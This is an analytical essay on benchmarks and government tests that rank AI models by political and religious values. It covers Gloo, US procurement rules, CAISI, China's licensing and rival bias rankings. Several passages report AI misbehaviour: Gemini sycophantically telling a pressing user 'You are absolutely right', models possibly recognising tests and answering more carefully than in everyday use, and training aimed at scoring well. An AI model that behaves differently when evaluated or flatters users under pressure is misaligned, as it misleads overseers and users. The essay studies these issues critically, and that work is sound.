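| Claude Sonnet 4 | 78 | 62 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 falls from joint second to last when the standard changes, although only one point separates it from the model above it. The two standards differ most on faith, as one would expect. In the December results, which the *Flourishing AI Insights Report* covers, the average faith score was 79 on the general benchmark and 48 on the Christian one, while the average health score fell only from 80 to 75. A secular reader wouldn't see the 48 as a fault. Because Gloo names the standard in the title, that reader can at least tell what the number means, which is harder with a score for "balance" or "alignment".

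### Does a disclaimer cancel the endorsement?

Gloo writes in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* that "the goal was never to claim that one worldview should dominate AI". The company says it wants to reveal the assumptions already present in models, and it invites other traditions to build their own benchmarks.

There is a good case for taking such statements at face value. "This model's answers are closest to Christian teaching" can be true whether or not Christianity is true, and an atheist could use Gloo's list to choose the lowest-ranked model. Chang and colleagues rank models for both conservatism and deep ecology, and readers wouldn't conclude that the researchers hold both views. If raters were responsible for every careless reading, they could hardly publish any comparison of values.

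Critics can reply that a rater's other words and actions may contradict the disclaimer. Gloo announced its benchmark under a headline saying that it exposed how AI "misses" Christian values, and wrote that models routinely fail to give biblically grounded answers. Calling this a failure implies that the models ought to have met the standard. Axios' *Boulder-based Gloo evaluates AI on faith values* (2026) also reports that the company wants to shape how developers train AI for religious and values-based settings. Gloo could reasonably answer that it endorses a Christian standard only for those settings, but that is still an endorsement. The same problem arises when EuroSafeAI calls its scores "indicative" but presents them as letter grades on a "certificate".

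Disclaimers also tend to get lost when other people report the result. Parameter's *Qwen and DeepSeek edge out US AI models* covered Gloo's scores as a race in which Chinese models had "outperformed" American ones. In *So apparently I should be using ChatGPT*, Belshaw responded to a chart of models' answers on political issues by naming the model that best matched his values, although he considers its developer "morally bankrupt". OECD's *ADL Finds xAI's Grok Chatbot Fails to Detect and Counters Antisemitism* (2026) logged the ADL's findings, including Grok's last place, in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents. A notice on the page warns against reporting its contents as the OECD's official views, but an advocacy group's ranking still appears in an intergovernmental organisation's record of incidents. These few cases show that people can ignore a disclaimer, but not how often they do.

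A disclaimer can therefore withdraw the claim that the top model is the best one overall, but not the judgement that this standard, out of all the possible ones, was worth publishing. It also does little about how other people use the list. One test of whether a rater is only describing models is whether the rater would mind if every developer moved its model further from the reference point. The ADL would mind, and says so. Chang and colleagues would presumably not mind if every model scored lower on conservatism. A rater who would mind should defend the standard instead of disclaiming it.

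A rater who doesn't mean to endorse the standard behind a ranking can choose a format that makes this clear. The rater can name the standard in the column heading, as in "closest to the average Swede", and list the models alphabetically. The rater can also publish rankings for several reference points side by side, which shows whether the same model comes first in each.

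## When a government sets the reference point

The ranking calculation is the same whether a newspaper or a government sets the reference point. But a government can cancel the contract of a developer whose model ranks last, refuse it a licence or close the national market to it, whereas a newspaper can only embarrass it. A developer can also answer one newspaper's standard by pointing to another's, but it can't do the same with a regulator because a country has only one internet regulator.

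Governments rarely need a full ranking. A government buyer or licensing authority only has to decide which models are acceptable, so official tests of models' values are mostly pass/fail.

### What US agencies may buy

President Trump signed an executive order in July 2025, which appears in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It tells agencies to buy only language models developed in line with two "Unbiased AI Principles":

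- Truth-seeking. Models must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- Ideological neutrality. Models must be nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

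The exception at the end makes the neutrality principle partly a disclosure rule. Vendors can reveal a model's ideological judgements by disclosing its standing instructions, specifications or test results, so a slanted model might qualify if its slant is documented. However, the only dogma the order names is associated with the left, and an agency that followed that example closely would look harder for left-wing slant than for right-wing slant.

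The president's budget office, OMB, turned the order into instructions that December. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) exempts national security systems and remains in force until December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise. Every vendor must supply an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. Agencies may also ask for the results and methods of the vendor's bias tests, the model's standing instructions, and any changes made to satisfy a foreign government.

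The memo sets no test or pass mark. Hickok (2026) criticised it for letting vendors evaluate themselves. A footnote allows agencies to use the disclosures when comparing bids, provided the call for bids lists this as a criterion. An agency that did so could privately rank models by their values and use the ranking to help decide who wins the contract.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, then drafted a standard contract clause. The first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), restored a phrase similar to "such as DEI", which OMB had left out when it restated the principles, and dropped the exception for judgements that users can see. It would also have let the government test models with its own benchmarks and keep the questions and methods secret. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to parts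 of a revised draft, and the principles were among the disputed points, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026).

The final clause took effect on October 19, 2026. GSA issued it as a deviation from its existing regulations, and formal rulemaking is still to come, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the main changes. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have the model put accuracy and objectivity first, a softer version of truth-seeking. The clause drops the ban on partisan judgements, so neutrality is no longer a contractor's duty, but the government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content".

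The penalties have changed too. The executive order made vendors pay the cost of removing a model if an agency ended the contract for noncompliance. The clause caps that liability at 25% of the affected order's value. But the government can now suspend a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the vendor had dealt with the problem.

The executive order still binds agencies, and contractors must still provide documents about the principles on request. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement lawyer at George Washington University, told Will that the changes reflect "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually" (*‘Hallelujah’*, 2026).

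### Scoring models against Beijing's line

The US government has also published scores for models' political answers. *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models* (Pakistan Today, July 2025) reported that the State and Commerce Departments were asking Chinese models a standard set of questions, in Chinese and English, to see how closely the answers followed Beijing's positions. That September, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) released an evaluation that included such a test.

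NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, mostly on subjects other than values, such as software engineering and security. On politically sensitive questions, the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 matched misleading party talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones.

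A multiple like "four times" depends on the models used for comparison. If the American models' rate doubled, the multiple would fall from four to two even if DeepSeek's answers stayed the same. The American models' rate can also vary with language. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in Fortune that GPT-4o and Claude Opus also gave more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese than in English.

CAISI used a clearer measure in November 2025, when it evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The "CCP alignment score" is the average percentage of party talking points that a model agrees with when it answers a question from the dataset. A reply that agreed with one of four talking points would score 25%. Kimi scored about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English, with minimal scores in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI charted it beside GPT-5, a Qwen model and two DeepSeek models. The test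 used more questions than the earlier one, so its scores can't be compared with the figures for V3.1.

These scores seem to detect something real. CAISI found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 was the most censored Chinese model it had tested, and the China Media Project (2025), using data from the non-profit SpeechMap.ai, had already called it DeepSeek's most strictly controlled release to that date. But the reference point is a position to avoid, so the score doesn't show which positions a model takes instead. A model that repeated Moscow's talking points, or Washington's, could score zero. Penalising "inaccurate and misleading" narratives amounts to a test of accuracy, but penalising any agreement with a party's talking points would also penalise a model for repeating a true one.

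The publisher has an interest in the outcome. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the DeepSeek results, he said that "American AI dominates" and promised to keep it ahead. Officials also control when results come out. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but that the results went unpublished for months. The more recent *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) focuses on hacking ability rather than political narratives.

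### China's test before launch

China's rules apply to private users as well as government buyers. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public in China to uphold "core socialist values". Officially, these are twelve broad ideals, including democracy, equality and patriotism. The Washington Times (2025) calls the phrase a euphemism for supporting the ruling party's narratives. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities.

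A technical document from 2024, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, turns this into numbers. A national standard based on it, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks. Those under core socialist values include inciting subversion of state power and damaging the country's image, but also promoting terrorism and obscenity, which many other governments restrict. The provider has to build three sets of questions:

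| Question set | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable answers |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The last row stops a provider from passing with a model that refuses every question about China. The questions in that row must cover subjects such as the country's political system, history and heroes, and the model may refuse only 15 in a sample of 300, so it has to discuss these subjects acceptably.

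The 90% mark pools very different risks, so a model can reach it while doing badly on one of them. If a fifth of the questions concerned core socialist values, a sample of 1,000 would contain about 200 of them. A model could get half of those wrong and still reach 90% if it got the rest right, although the regulator could still refuse to register it.

The public can see which services the regulator has registered but not how they scored on the licensing test. Chinese developers do advertise their results on C-Eval and CMMLU, two separate domestic benchmarks that include political content (China Media Project, 2025).

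The three arrangements differ most in what failure costs:

| | US procurement | CAISI's narrative scores | China's licensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the test | Vendors, though the government may add its own | Government | Providers, to an official specification |
| Who sees the results | The purchasing agency | The public, if officials release them | The regulator |
| Cost of failure | Suspension or loss of a contract, plus limited removal costs | Bad publicity | No legal public launch in China |

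### Should a state judge viewpoints at all?

Many liberal philosophers think that a state should not take sides on such questions. Ronald Dworkin, for instance, argued in the essay *Liberalism* (1978) that government should stay neutral about what makes a life good. Applied to AI models, the argument runs:

1. Citizens reasonably disagree about moral and political questions.
2. The state acts with the money and authority of all of them, so it shouldn't favour one side's answers.
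3. A state that scores models by their closeness to a political position favours that position.
4. It should therefore leave such scoring to private raters, whom people are free to ignore.

A government could reply that its reference point is neutrality itself. That reply is weak if the official definition of neutrality names only one side's dogma. The definition may also not last. Brookings describes Trump's policy as the inverse of President Biden's, which emphasised equity and protection from discrimination. Some philosophers reject the second step instead. Raz, for example, thought that governments may promote worthwhile ways of living. But someone who agrees with him might still not trust a particular administration to decide which political answers are worthwhile.

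US free-speech law contains a narrower version of the argument. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a state may not interfere with private speech to achieve its own idea of ideological balance. That case concerned what social media companies choose to show. If a model's answers count as its developer's speech, which is disputed, a law requiring every chatbot to be politically neutral would be hard to defend under the First Amendment.

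A government can reply that, like any customer, it may specify what it buys. A school system ordering a history textbook can say what the book should cover without censoring anyone, and other publishers can still sell different books. The Supreme Court accepted a strong form of this argument in *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), when it allowed the government to fund family-planning services on condition that the funded projects did not counsel patients about abortion. The executive order also distinguishes buying from regulating, stating that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models in the private market but has an obligation not to buy ones that sacrifice accuracy to ideology.

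This reply is convincing when the requirement helps the tool do its job. A tax office has good reason to want a chatbot that answers questions about deductions without adding political opinions. OMB itself says neutrality will probably matter less than truthfulness for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents.

CAISI's scores need a different defence because they aren't part of a purchase. Officials may publicly criticise a company's product, as long as they don't threaten those who use it. The Supreme Court drew roughly this line between persuasion and coercion in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024).

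### Where buying ends

A government can specify the product it buys, but that doesn't give it the right to control everything else the supplier says. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS must adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. The government could decide what its money paid for, but couldn't use the money to control the groups' speech outside the programme. For AI, the equivalent question is whether a condition affects only the version that federal employees use.

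A developer could technically meet a government's requirement with extra instructions or filters for government users and leave the public version alone. Anthropic's standing instructions, for example, change how Claude handles political requests on the company's website without retraining. GSA's first draft would have tested systems "as deployed and configured for government users", which limits the requirement to the government version. The executive order is broader because it covers how a model is developed. Developers usually train one model for all their customers, so retraining it to satisfy an agency changes it for everyone.

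Vague standards also encourage developers to change the public version. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final clause was much less open to political abuse than the drafts, but still saw some room for an official "to force the hand of a vendor". A company that can't predict what a test will penalise may decide it is cheaper to avoid contested answers everywhere than to maintain two versions. Publishing the test would reduce this risk, though developers could then train their models to pass it.

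Other federal actions have gone beyond specifying a product. When Trump signed the order, he encouraged "all American companies" to reject "poisonous Marxism" in technology, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). This was only a request, but it came from the head of a government that buys AI. Another executive order, from March 2026, directs agencies not to do business with contractors that engage in racially discriminatory DEI activities, according to a GSA document. That condition concerns the company's conduct rather than its model's output. Rules against discrimination by federal contractors go back decades, so the condition isn't improper merely because it covers conduct, but the government's right to specify a product can't justify it.

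China's government can't defend its licensing rules as a buyer could, because the rules deliberately cover the whole domestic public. They also affect people abroad. CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, asked Chinese models about politics and human rights in other countries. On sensitive topics, Kimi switched to Communist Party messaging in about a third of its answers and DeepSeek in about a quarter, whichever country the question concerned.

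Products that foreign developers build on these models may or may not inherit the slant. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, describes a DeepSeek model that claimed there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, and a model distilled from it that said there was. *Guided Intelligence*, from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, reports that developers building on Chinese models consistently struggled to remove the party's guidance. Distillation may explain some of the difference, since it trains a new model on an older one's answers, while other developers start from the Chinese model itself. A buyer outside China therefore can't infer a product's political slant from the model it was built on, and would have to test the finished product.

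## Whether rival rankings agree

Several raters have tested overlapping sets of models for political bias, and their rankings disagree badly. Of the four models included in all the tests below, three come first on one list and last on another. The rankings disagree mostly because the raters measured different behaviour, but also because of small samples and accidents of wording.

### The Washington Post test and its replication

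In June 2026 the Washington Post asked six models 30 political questions each, and recorded whether each answer gave only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones, or both. The models had to answer in at most 30 words, at a ninth-grade reading level. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports how often each model gave only left-leaning arguments:

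| Model | Only left-leaning arguments (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 |
| Arya | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43 |
| Grok 4.3 | 40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 |

Gab, a right-wing social network, says it built its Arya model on conservative principles. Gemini gave both sides in all its other answers.

Claude gave 13 answers with only left-leaning arguments and Grok gave 12, a difference of one answer in 30, or 3.3 percentage points. The ranking ignores answers with only right-leaning arguments, and counting those too would put Claude ahead. Grok gave more of them than any other model, and GPT-5.5 gave one, so Grok gave at least two. It therefore presented both sides at most 16 times, against 17 for Claude.

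An independent researcher later repeated the test on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. With the Post's own instructions the results were similar (38% for Claude, for example), but they changed a great deal as the researcher relaxed the conditions one after another:

| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left only (%) | Claude Opus 4.8, left only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published results | 80.0 | 43.3 |
| No word limit | 62.0 | 16.7 |
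| No standing instructions at all | 34.0 | 9.3 |
| Fringe questions also left out | 15.8 | 0 |

The word limit matters because 30 words leave little room for a second argument. Telling the models not to give "the essay" a title may also have encouraged one-sided answers, since essays often argue for one side, but the effect was within the margin of error.

The researcher kept a question only if at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. For instance, this rule removed a question about whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. Most Republicans would answer no, so that answer from a model doesn't indicate much left-wing bias.

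The replication refutes the idea that GPT-5.5 gives ordinary users only the left-wing case four times out of five, but it doesn't show that the model is neutral. Even without the fringe questions, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers at least slightly favored the left-leaning side, and 21.1% failed to present right-leaning arguments substantively. For Claude, 29.5% of answers favored the left, but all of those still treated right-leaning arguments seriously. The judges were newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic scoring the same companies' older models, so they might share some of those models' leanings. The researcher checked samples by hand, though, and one judge's labels matched the Post's in 178 of 180 cases.

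The Post's conditions also have some value, because a very short answer shows which argument a model gives first. That is a kind of lean, though few users would ever see it in such a short answer.

Claude was less one-sided than GPT-5.5 under every set of conditions, so that part of the Post's ranking seems reliable, though the percentages do not. The replication didn't test the other four models, and Gemini's large lead might have shrunk or disappeared if its competitors had had room to give both sides.

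### Vetto's long conversations

Vetto, a company that sells evaluations, tested how well models stay neutral when a user argues with them. Another model, Qwen 235B, played users with defined political views in 54 scenarios and kept up the pressure for 26 to 30 messages. Each tested model went through every scenario three times. Four judge models marked the transcripts on up to 11 criteria, such as acknowledging other views, keeping the same position under pressure, and declining to endorse a side.

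Grok 4.3 met 72% of the criteria, Claude Opus 4.8 57%, Claude Fable 5 55% and GPT-5.5 34%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the Post found to be the most balanced model by a wide margin, came last with 30%.

The models hardly differed on some criteria. When users asked for a comparison of policies, all five gave each policy similar detail at least 85% of the time. The big differences were on the criteria about giving in to pressure from users. When users pressed for a verdict, Grok declined cleanly 59% of the time, Claude Opus 19%, GPT-5.5 4% and Gemini 3%.

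One of Vetto's conversations shows how Gemini could do so well on one test and so badly on the other. The user, a New York nurse with strong Democratic convictions, wanted Gemini to confirm that the economy had been better under Biden than under Trump. Gemini first replied that both sides could point to different measures and that no answer was universally accepted. The Post would have seen only an answer like this one. By its twelfth turn, Gemini was telling her "You are absolutely right", although she had offered no new evidence, only more emotion.

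Vetto's order also depends on the users' politics. With economically left-wing users, Grok met 80% of the criteria and Claude Opus met 47%. With right-wing users, Grok met 66% and Claude 65%, and Gemini overtakes GPT-5.5 by 39% to 31%. Vetto used equal numbers of each kind of user, so its overall scores don't show these differences. But each of these figures comes from only 18 scenarios, and Vetto itself calls the pattern suggestive.

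### Anthropic's even-handedness test

Anthropic published a different kind of test in November 2025. It gives a model pairs of matched requests from opposing political sides. The model passes if it helps both sides comparably, or declines both when the request is unacceptable. GPT-5 scored 89% and Llama 4 66%, according to eWeek's *Anthropic*.

The order changes when models are ranked by how often they mention opposing views, which the test also records. Llama 4 did so in 31% of its answers and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 28%, even though Llama 4 had lagged on even-handedness. A reader who used this measure to judge even-handedness would have misjudged Llama 4.

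Phan and colleagues ran the test on newer models. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91%, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored 90%, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 82% and Grok 4.3 scored 53%. Grok had also come last in their own test of political consistency, which averages scores for tone and helpfulness.

### Measuring the agreement

Four models appear in all of these tests, if we treat Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 as one model:

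| Model | The Post | Vetto | Phan and colleagues' average | Anthropic's test, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude Opus | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2= |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2= |

Kendall's tau measures how far two rankings agree. It takes every pair of items and checks whether the two rankings put them in the same order. If *C* pairs agree, *D* pairs disagree and there are *n* items,

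$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

A tau of 1 means identical orders, −1 means exactly opposite orders, and 0 means that agreements and disagreements cancel out. Four models make six pairs. For the Post and Vetto they are:

- Grok and Claude: both put Grok higher.
- Grok and GPT-5.5: both put Grok higher.
- Claude and GPT-5.5: both put Claude higher.
- Gemini and Grok: the Post puts Gemini higher, Vetto Grok.
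- Gemini and Claude: the Post puts Gemini higher, Vetto Claude.
- Gemini and GPT-5.5: the Post puts Gemini higher, Vetto GPT-5.5.

So tau is (3 − 3)/6 = 0. Without Gemini, the two rankings would be identical. If the Post had counted one-sided answers of either kind, Claude and Grok would have swapped places and tau would have been (2 − 4)/6 = −0.33.

The other comparisons give no more support for a single underlying order. Phan and colleagues' average has a tau of −0.33 with the Post's order and −0.67 with Vetto's. Vetto's order and the order from Anthropic's test disagree on every pair of models except one, which Anthropic's test leaves tied.

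Four models are too few to prove much, however. They can be ranked in 24 orders, so two unrelated rankings would match perfectly one time in 24 and have a tau of exactly zero six times in 24, more often than any other value. For unrelated rankings without ties, tau has a standard deviation of 0.49 with four models and 0.16 with 20. A tau of zero here could therefore come from two unrelated tests or from two that would agree fairly well on a longer list of models.

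Some rankings agree. In a Stanford-led study, 10,007 Americans compared models' answers and saw the most slant in OpenAI's models and the least in Google's, as the Post's result would suggest. Both tests used single answers rather than long arguments, and they may also have detected similar faults. The Stanford Graduate School of Business describes an answer against the death penalty that mentioned neither victims' families nor deterrence, and that people saw as left-leaning. The Post would presumably have classified such an answer as left only.

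### Different behaviour or bad measurement?

Two tests can disagree because they measure different things, or because they measure one thing badly. Measurement error pulls the correlation between two tests towards zero. The standard formula is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_1 R_2}$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the correlation between the qualities that the tests measure, and $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the tests' reliabilities, meaning how well each would correlate with a rerun of itself. If two tests measured exactly the same quality with reliabilities of 0.5, their results would correlate at only about 0.5. A rater can find out which problem it has by repeating its own test with changes that shouldn't matter. If the order changes, the test is unreliable. If each test keeps its own order and they still disagree, they are measuring different things.

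The largest disagreements look like real differences in behaviour. Grok is 37 points behind the next of the four models on Anthropic's test and 15 points ahead of the next model on Vetto's, and errors that big in opposite directions are unlikely. Grok's two results are compatible, because a model could write a better essay for one side than for the other and still refuse, however hard a user pushed, to say which side it supported. Gemini's are also compatible, since it starts out balanced and then gives way when pushed.

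Sometimes the tests reward opposite behaviour, a conflict that better measurement can't resolve. On the question about military conquest, only Gemini offered an argument in favour, saying that new territory could strengthen the US economy. The Post counted this as giving both sides. But the manipulation techniques that Phan and colleagues' judge looks for include "false balance", which means treating a fringe view as equal to a consensus.

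Raters should, however, show models with nearly equal results as tied. One answer separates Claude from Grok on the Post's list, and one point separates Gemini from GPT-5.5 and Claude on Anthropic's test. On Phan and colleagues' list, GPT-5.5 leads Gemini by 0.6 points.

### Question format

Asking models to choose from fixed options can give very different results from letting them write freely. Phan and colleagues had models choose between US policy proposals and placed them on an axis with simulated politicians, where Joe Biden scored −9.4 and Donald Trump +9.7. GPT-5.5 scored −8.0, Claude Opus 4.7 scored −5.0, and Grok 4.3 scored +3.0, on the Republican side. Yet in the Post's test, Grok gave only left-leaning arguments more often than only right-leaning ones.

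The contrast is sharper for voting advice. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) describes a study, reported by TechCrunch, in which researchers told models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 midterm races and not to hedge. Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%. OpenAI objected that the researchers had used its developer interface and that people don't see such answers in ChatGPT. Findings from the Center for Information Technology Policy support this objection. When its participants asked ChatGPT for voting advice from their own accounts, it endorsed a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers.

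Both results can be right. The forced choice reveals a lean that doesn't normally appear in the model's answers, and the ordinary question shows what users get. A ranking of hidden leans would be useful to someone who plans to let a model make decisions unsupervised, but the ordinary answers matter more to a voter looking for information.

A model's result on a political questionnaire depends partly on how the test is given. The Political Compass Test asks people how strongly they agree with 62 statements and places them on an economic axis and a social one. Lott gives it to chatbots every day on the website Tracking AI. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave it to eight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families in 14 languages, using 300 combinations of wording, answer format, option order and other details. The phrasing of the instructions,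 the language and the answer format all significantly affected where a model landed. Asking a model to reason in free text before choosing an option also changed its position.

Debevc and colleagues also worked out from the questionnaire's scoring that a model which answers at random will on average land in the exact centre. A ranking by distance from the centre could therefore reward a model for not understanding the questions. This may have helped the small Gemma model that came first in Rozado's ranking, which used political quizzes as one of its four measures.

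The order of questions can matter even more. An early study concluded that ChatGPT had a liberal bias by comparing its own answers with those it gave as an average Democrat and as an average Republican. According to AI as Normal Technology's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, Colin Fraser found that with the two parties in the opposite order, the model's own answers mostly agreed with the Republican ones. The study also put all its questions into one prompt, and the model seems to have lost track of the task and started giving the same answer to everything.

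### Wording and language

Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, measured how much the language of a request matters compared with the choice of model. They asked 11 models to write about 14 topics in 16 languages, with ten passages in favour, ten against and ten neutral for each combination. For each model, topic and language, they trained a simple classifier to tell that model's "for" passages from its "against" passages, then used it to place the neutral passages between them. The average position of the neutral passages is the model's "neutral point" for that topic and language.

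Language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation in the neutral point, topic alone for 26%, and everything to do with the model for 12%. But systematic variation was only 12% of the total. The other 88% was variation among passages that the same model wrote on the same topic in the same language, from prompts that differed in genre, angle and wording. Everything to do with the model therefore accounted for about 1.4% of the total variation (0.12 × 0.12), so knowing which model wrote a single neutral passage helps very little in predicting where it will fall.

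Averaging over many prompts removes much of the noise, so ranking can still work, but 30 questions are too few to separate models with similar scores.

Language probably affects models' scores more than their order. When the language changed, the 11 models tended to shift in the same direction on the same topics. The average pattern of ten models correlated at 0.61 with the pattern of the eleventh, and at about 0.9 after correcting for noise. If every model shifts by a similar amount, their order stays the same. But all the models received the same translated phrases, so the translations may have caused part of the shared pattern. Language is still a good reason not to compare one rater's percentages with another's.

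The choice of topics has a similar effect. Amayuelas and colleagues applied Anthropic's even-handedness procedure to the passages for and against, and all 11 models did worst on gender, immigration and climate change. Between 60% and 75% of pairs passed on those topics, compared with 85.5% overall. A test that concentrated on those three topics would give every model a lower score.

### Judge models

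Judges differ in how strict they are. Amayuelas and colleagues had models from three developers grade the same pairs of passages, and the share each judge called even-handed ranged from 85.9% to 97.2%. These differences don't affect a ranking much if a strict judge marks every model down equally. Vetto's four judges all put the five models in the same order, though Grok scored 80% with the most generous judge and 62% with the strictest.

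Judges can also disagree about what the criterion means, and that can hurt one model more than another. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its judge, then had GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts as a check. The two judges differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 passed some pairs that Claude failed. In some of these, one reply only acknowledged that the issue was complex and didn't do what the user had asked. In others, both replies were helpful but one was clearly more persuasive. A model that often gives vague replies to one side would therefore rank higher with GPT-5 as judge. Anthropic's instructions left room for both readings, so neither judge was exactly wrong, and human graders might well have split the same way.

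### Models that recognise a test

All these tests depend on models answering a rater's questions as they would answer a user's. A model that recognised a test might answer more carefully than usual, and its score would overstate how balanced it is in everyday use. If every model did this equally, the ranking would not change. It would be wrong if some models were better at recognising tests, or if their developers had trained them more on such questions. Both the Post's rigid instructions and Vetto's relentless simulated users are unlike most real conversations, so a capable model could plausibly recognise either as a test.

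Raters can check for this by scoring real conversations too. OpenAI ran its own political bias test on a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all responses showed any sign of bias. The figure is so small partly because most responses aren't about politics. If one response in 200 were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 2% of the political ones. OpenAI also found moderate bias when test prompts were emotionally charged, which fits what Vetto saw under pressure. Outside raters can't see a company's traffic, but they can recruit volunteers to ask questions from their own accounts, as the Princeton researchers did before the midterms.

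## What developers do when they are ranked

A developer that wants a better rank can improve its model, improve only the behaviour that the rater measures, or send the rater a different model from the one it releases. Other developers may dispute the test or ignore it. So far, developers seem to have worked much harder to rise in rankings of general quality, which help them sell models, than in rankings of political bias.

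### What the theory predicts

In the 1970s, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down when officials use them for control, an idea now called Goodhart's law. In a value ranking, the pattern might be that even-handed models often mention opposing views. Once the ranking counts those mentions, a developer can train its model to add a sentence about the other side to every answer, and the count no longer shows much about whether the model is even-handed.

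*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) explains why behaviour that a ranking doesn't measure may get worse. When several tasks compete for a worker's time and the employer can measure only some of them, rewarding the measured tasks draws effort away from the others. In one of the paper's examples, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores spends less time encouraging curiosity. If the neglected work matters enough, a fixed wage may be better than a bonus.

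Suppose a developer has 100 hours to spend on how its model handles politics. It can work on short answers or on long conversations, and the benefit of each grows with the square root of the hours spent. With equal benefits, it would spend 50 hours on each. If a ranking of short answers doubles the benefit of working on them, the developer chooses *m*, the hours for short answers, to maximise

$$2\sqrt{m} + \sqrt{100 - m}$$

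The developer's best choice is to spend 80 hours on short answers and 20 on long conversations, which get less attention than they would without the ranking. This assumes the hours are fixed, since a developer that hired more people could improve both.

*Rankings and Reactivity* (Espeland and Sauder, 2007) describes such effects among US law schools. After *U.S. News & World Report* began ranking the schools, many moved money into scholarships for applicants with high test scores. Some admitted lower-scoring applicants as part-time students, whose scores didn't count, or gave unemployed graduates temporary jobs to raise the employment rate. Administrators who thought the rankings were invalid still felt they had to respond. A developer can retrain a model much faster than a law school can change its student body, which takes years.

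### Training a model to score well

Phan and colleagues show that a model can reach a high score with little training. Qwen3-14B, a small model from Alibaba, averaged 36.3% on their test of political consistency. After they trained it on about 1,000 prompts, it averaged 78.3%. Grok 4.1 Fast, the highest-scoring of the leading models, got 67.5%.

The topics came from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues. During training, the model wrote answers, a judge model scored them, and the model became more likely to produce answers like those that scored well. Half the prompts asked how good or bad a particular position, policy or figure was. For these, the reward ranged from −4 for a refusal to 2 for a thoughtful, direct answer.

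The other prompts simply asked the model to tell the user about a topic. Here the reward was one number for balance multiplied by another for helpfulness:

| | Unusable answer (0) | Sits on the fence (1) | Helpful (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced (4) | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| Somewhat slanted (2) | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Strongly slanted (1) | 0 | 1 | 3 |

A helpful answer receives four times the reward if it is balanced rather than strongly slanted. Phan and colleagues report that training only for balance led to hedging, while training only for helpfulness led to uncritical agreement.

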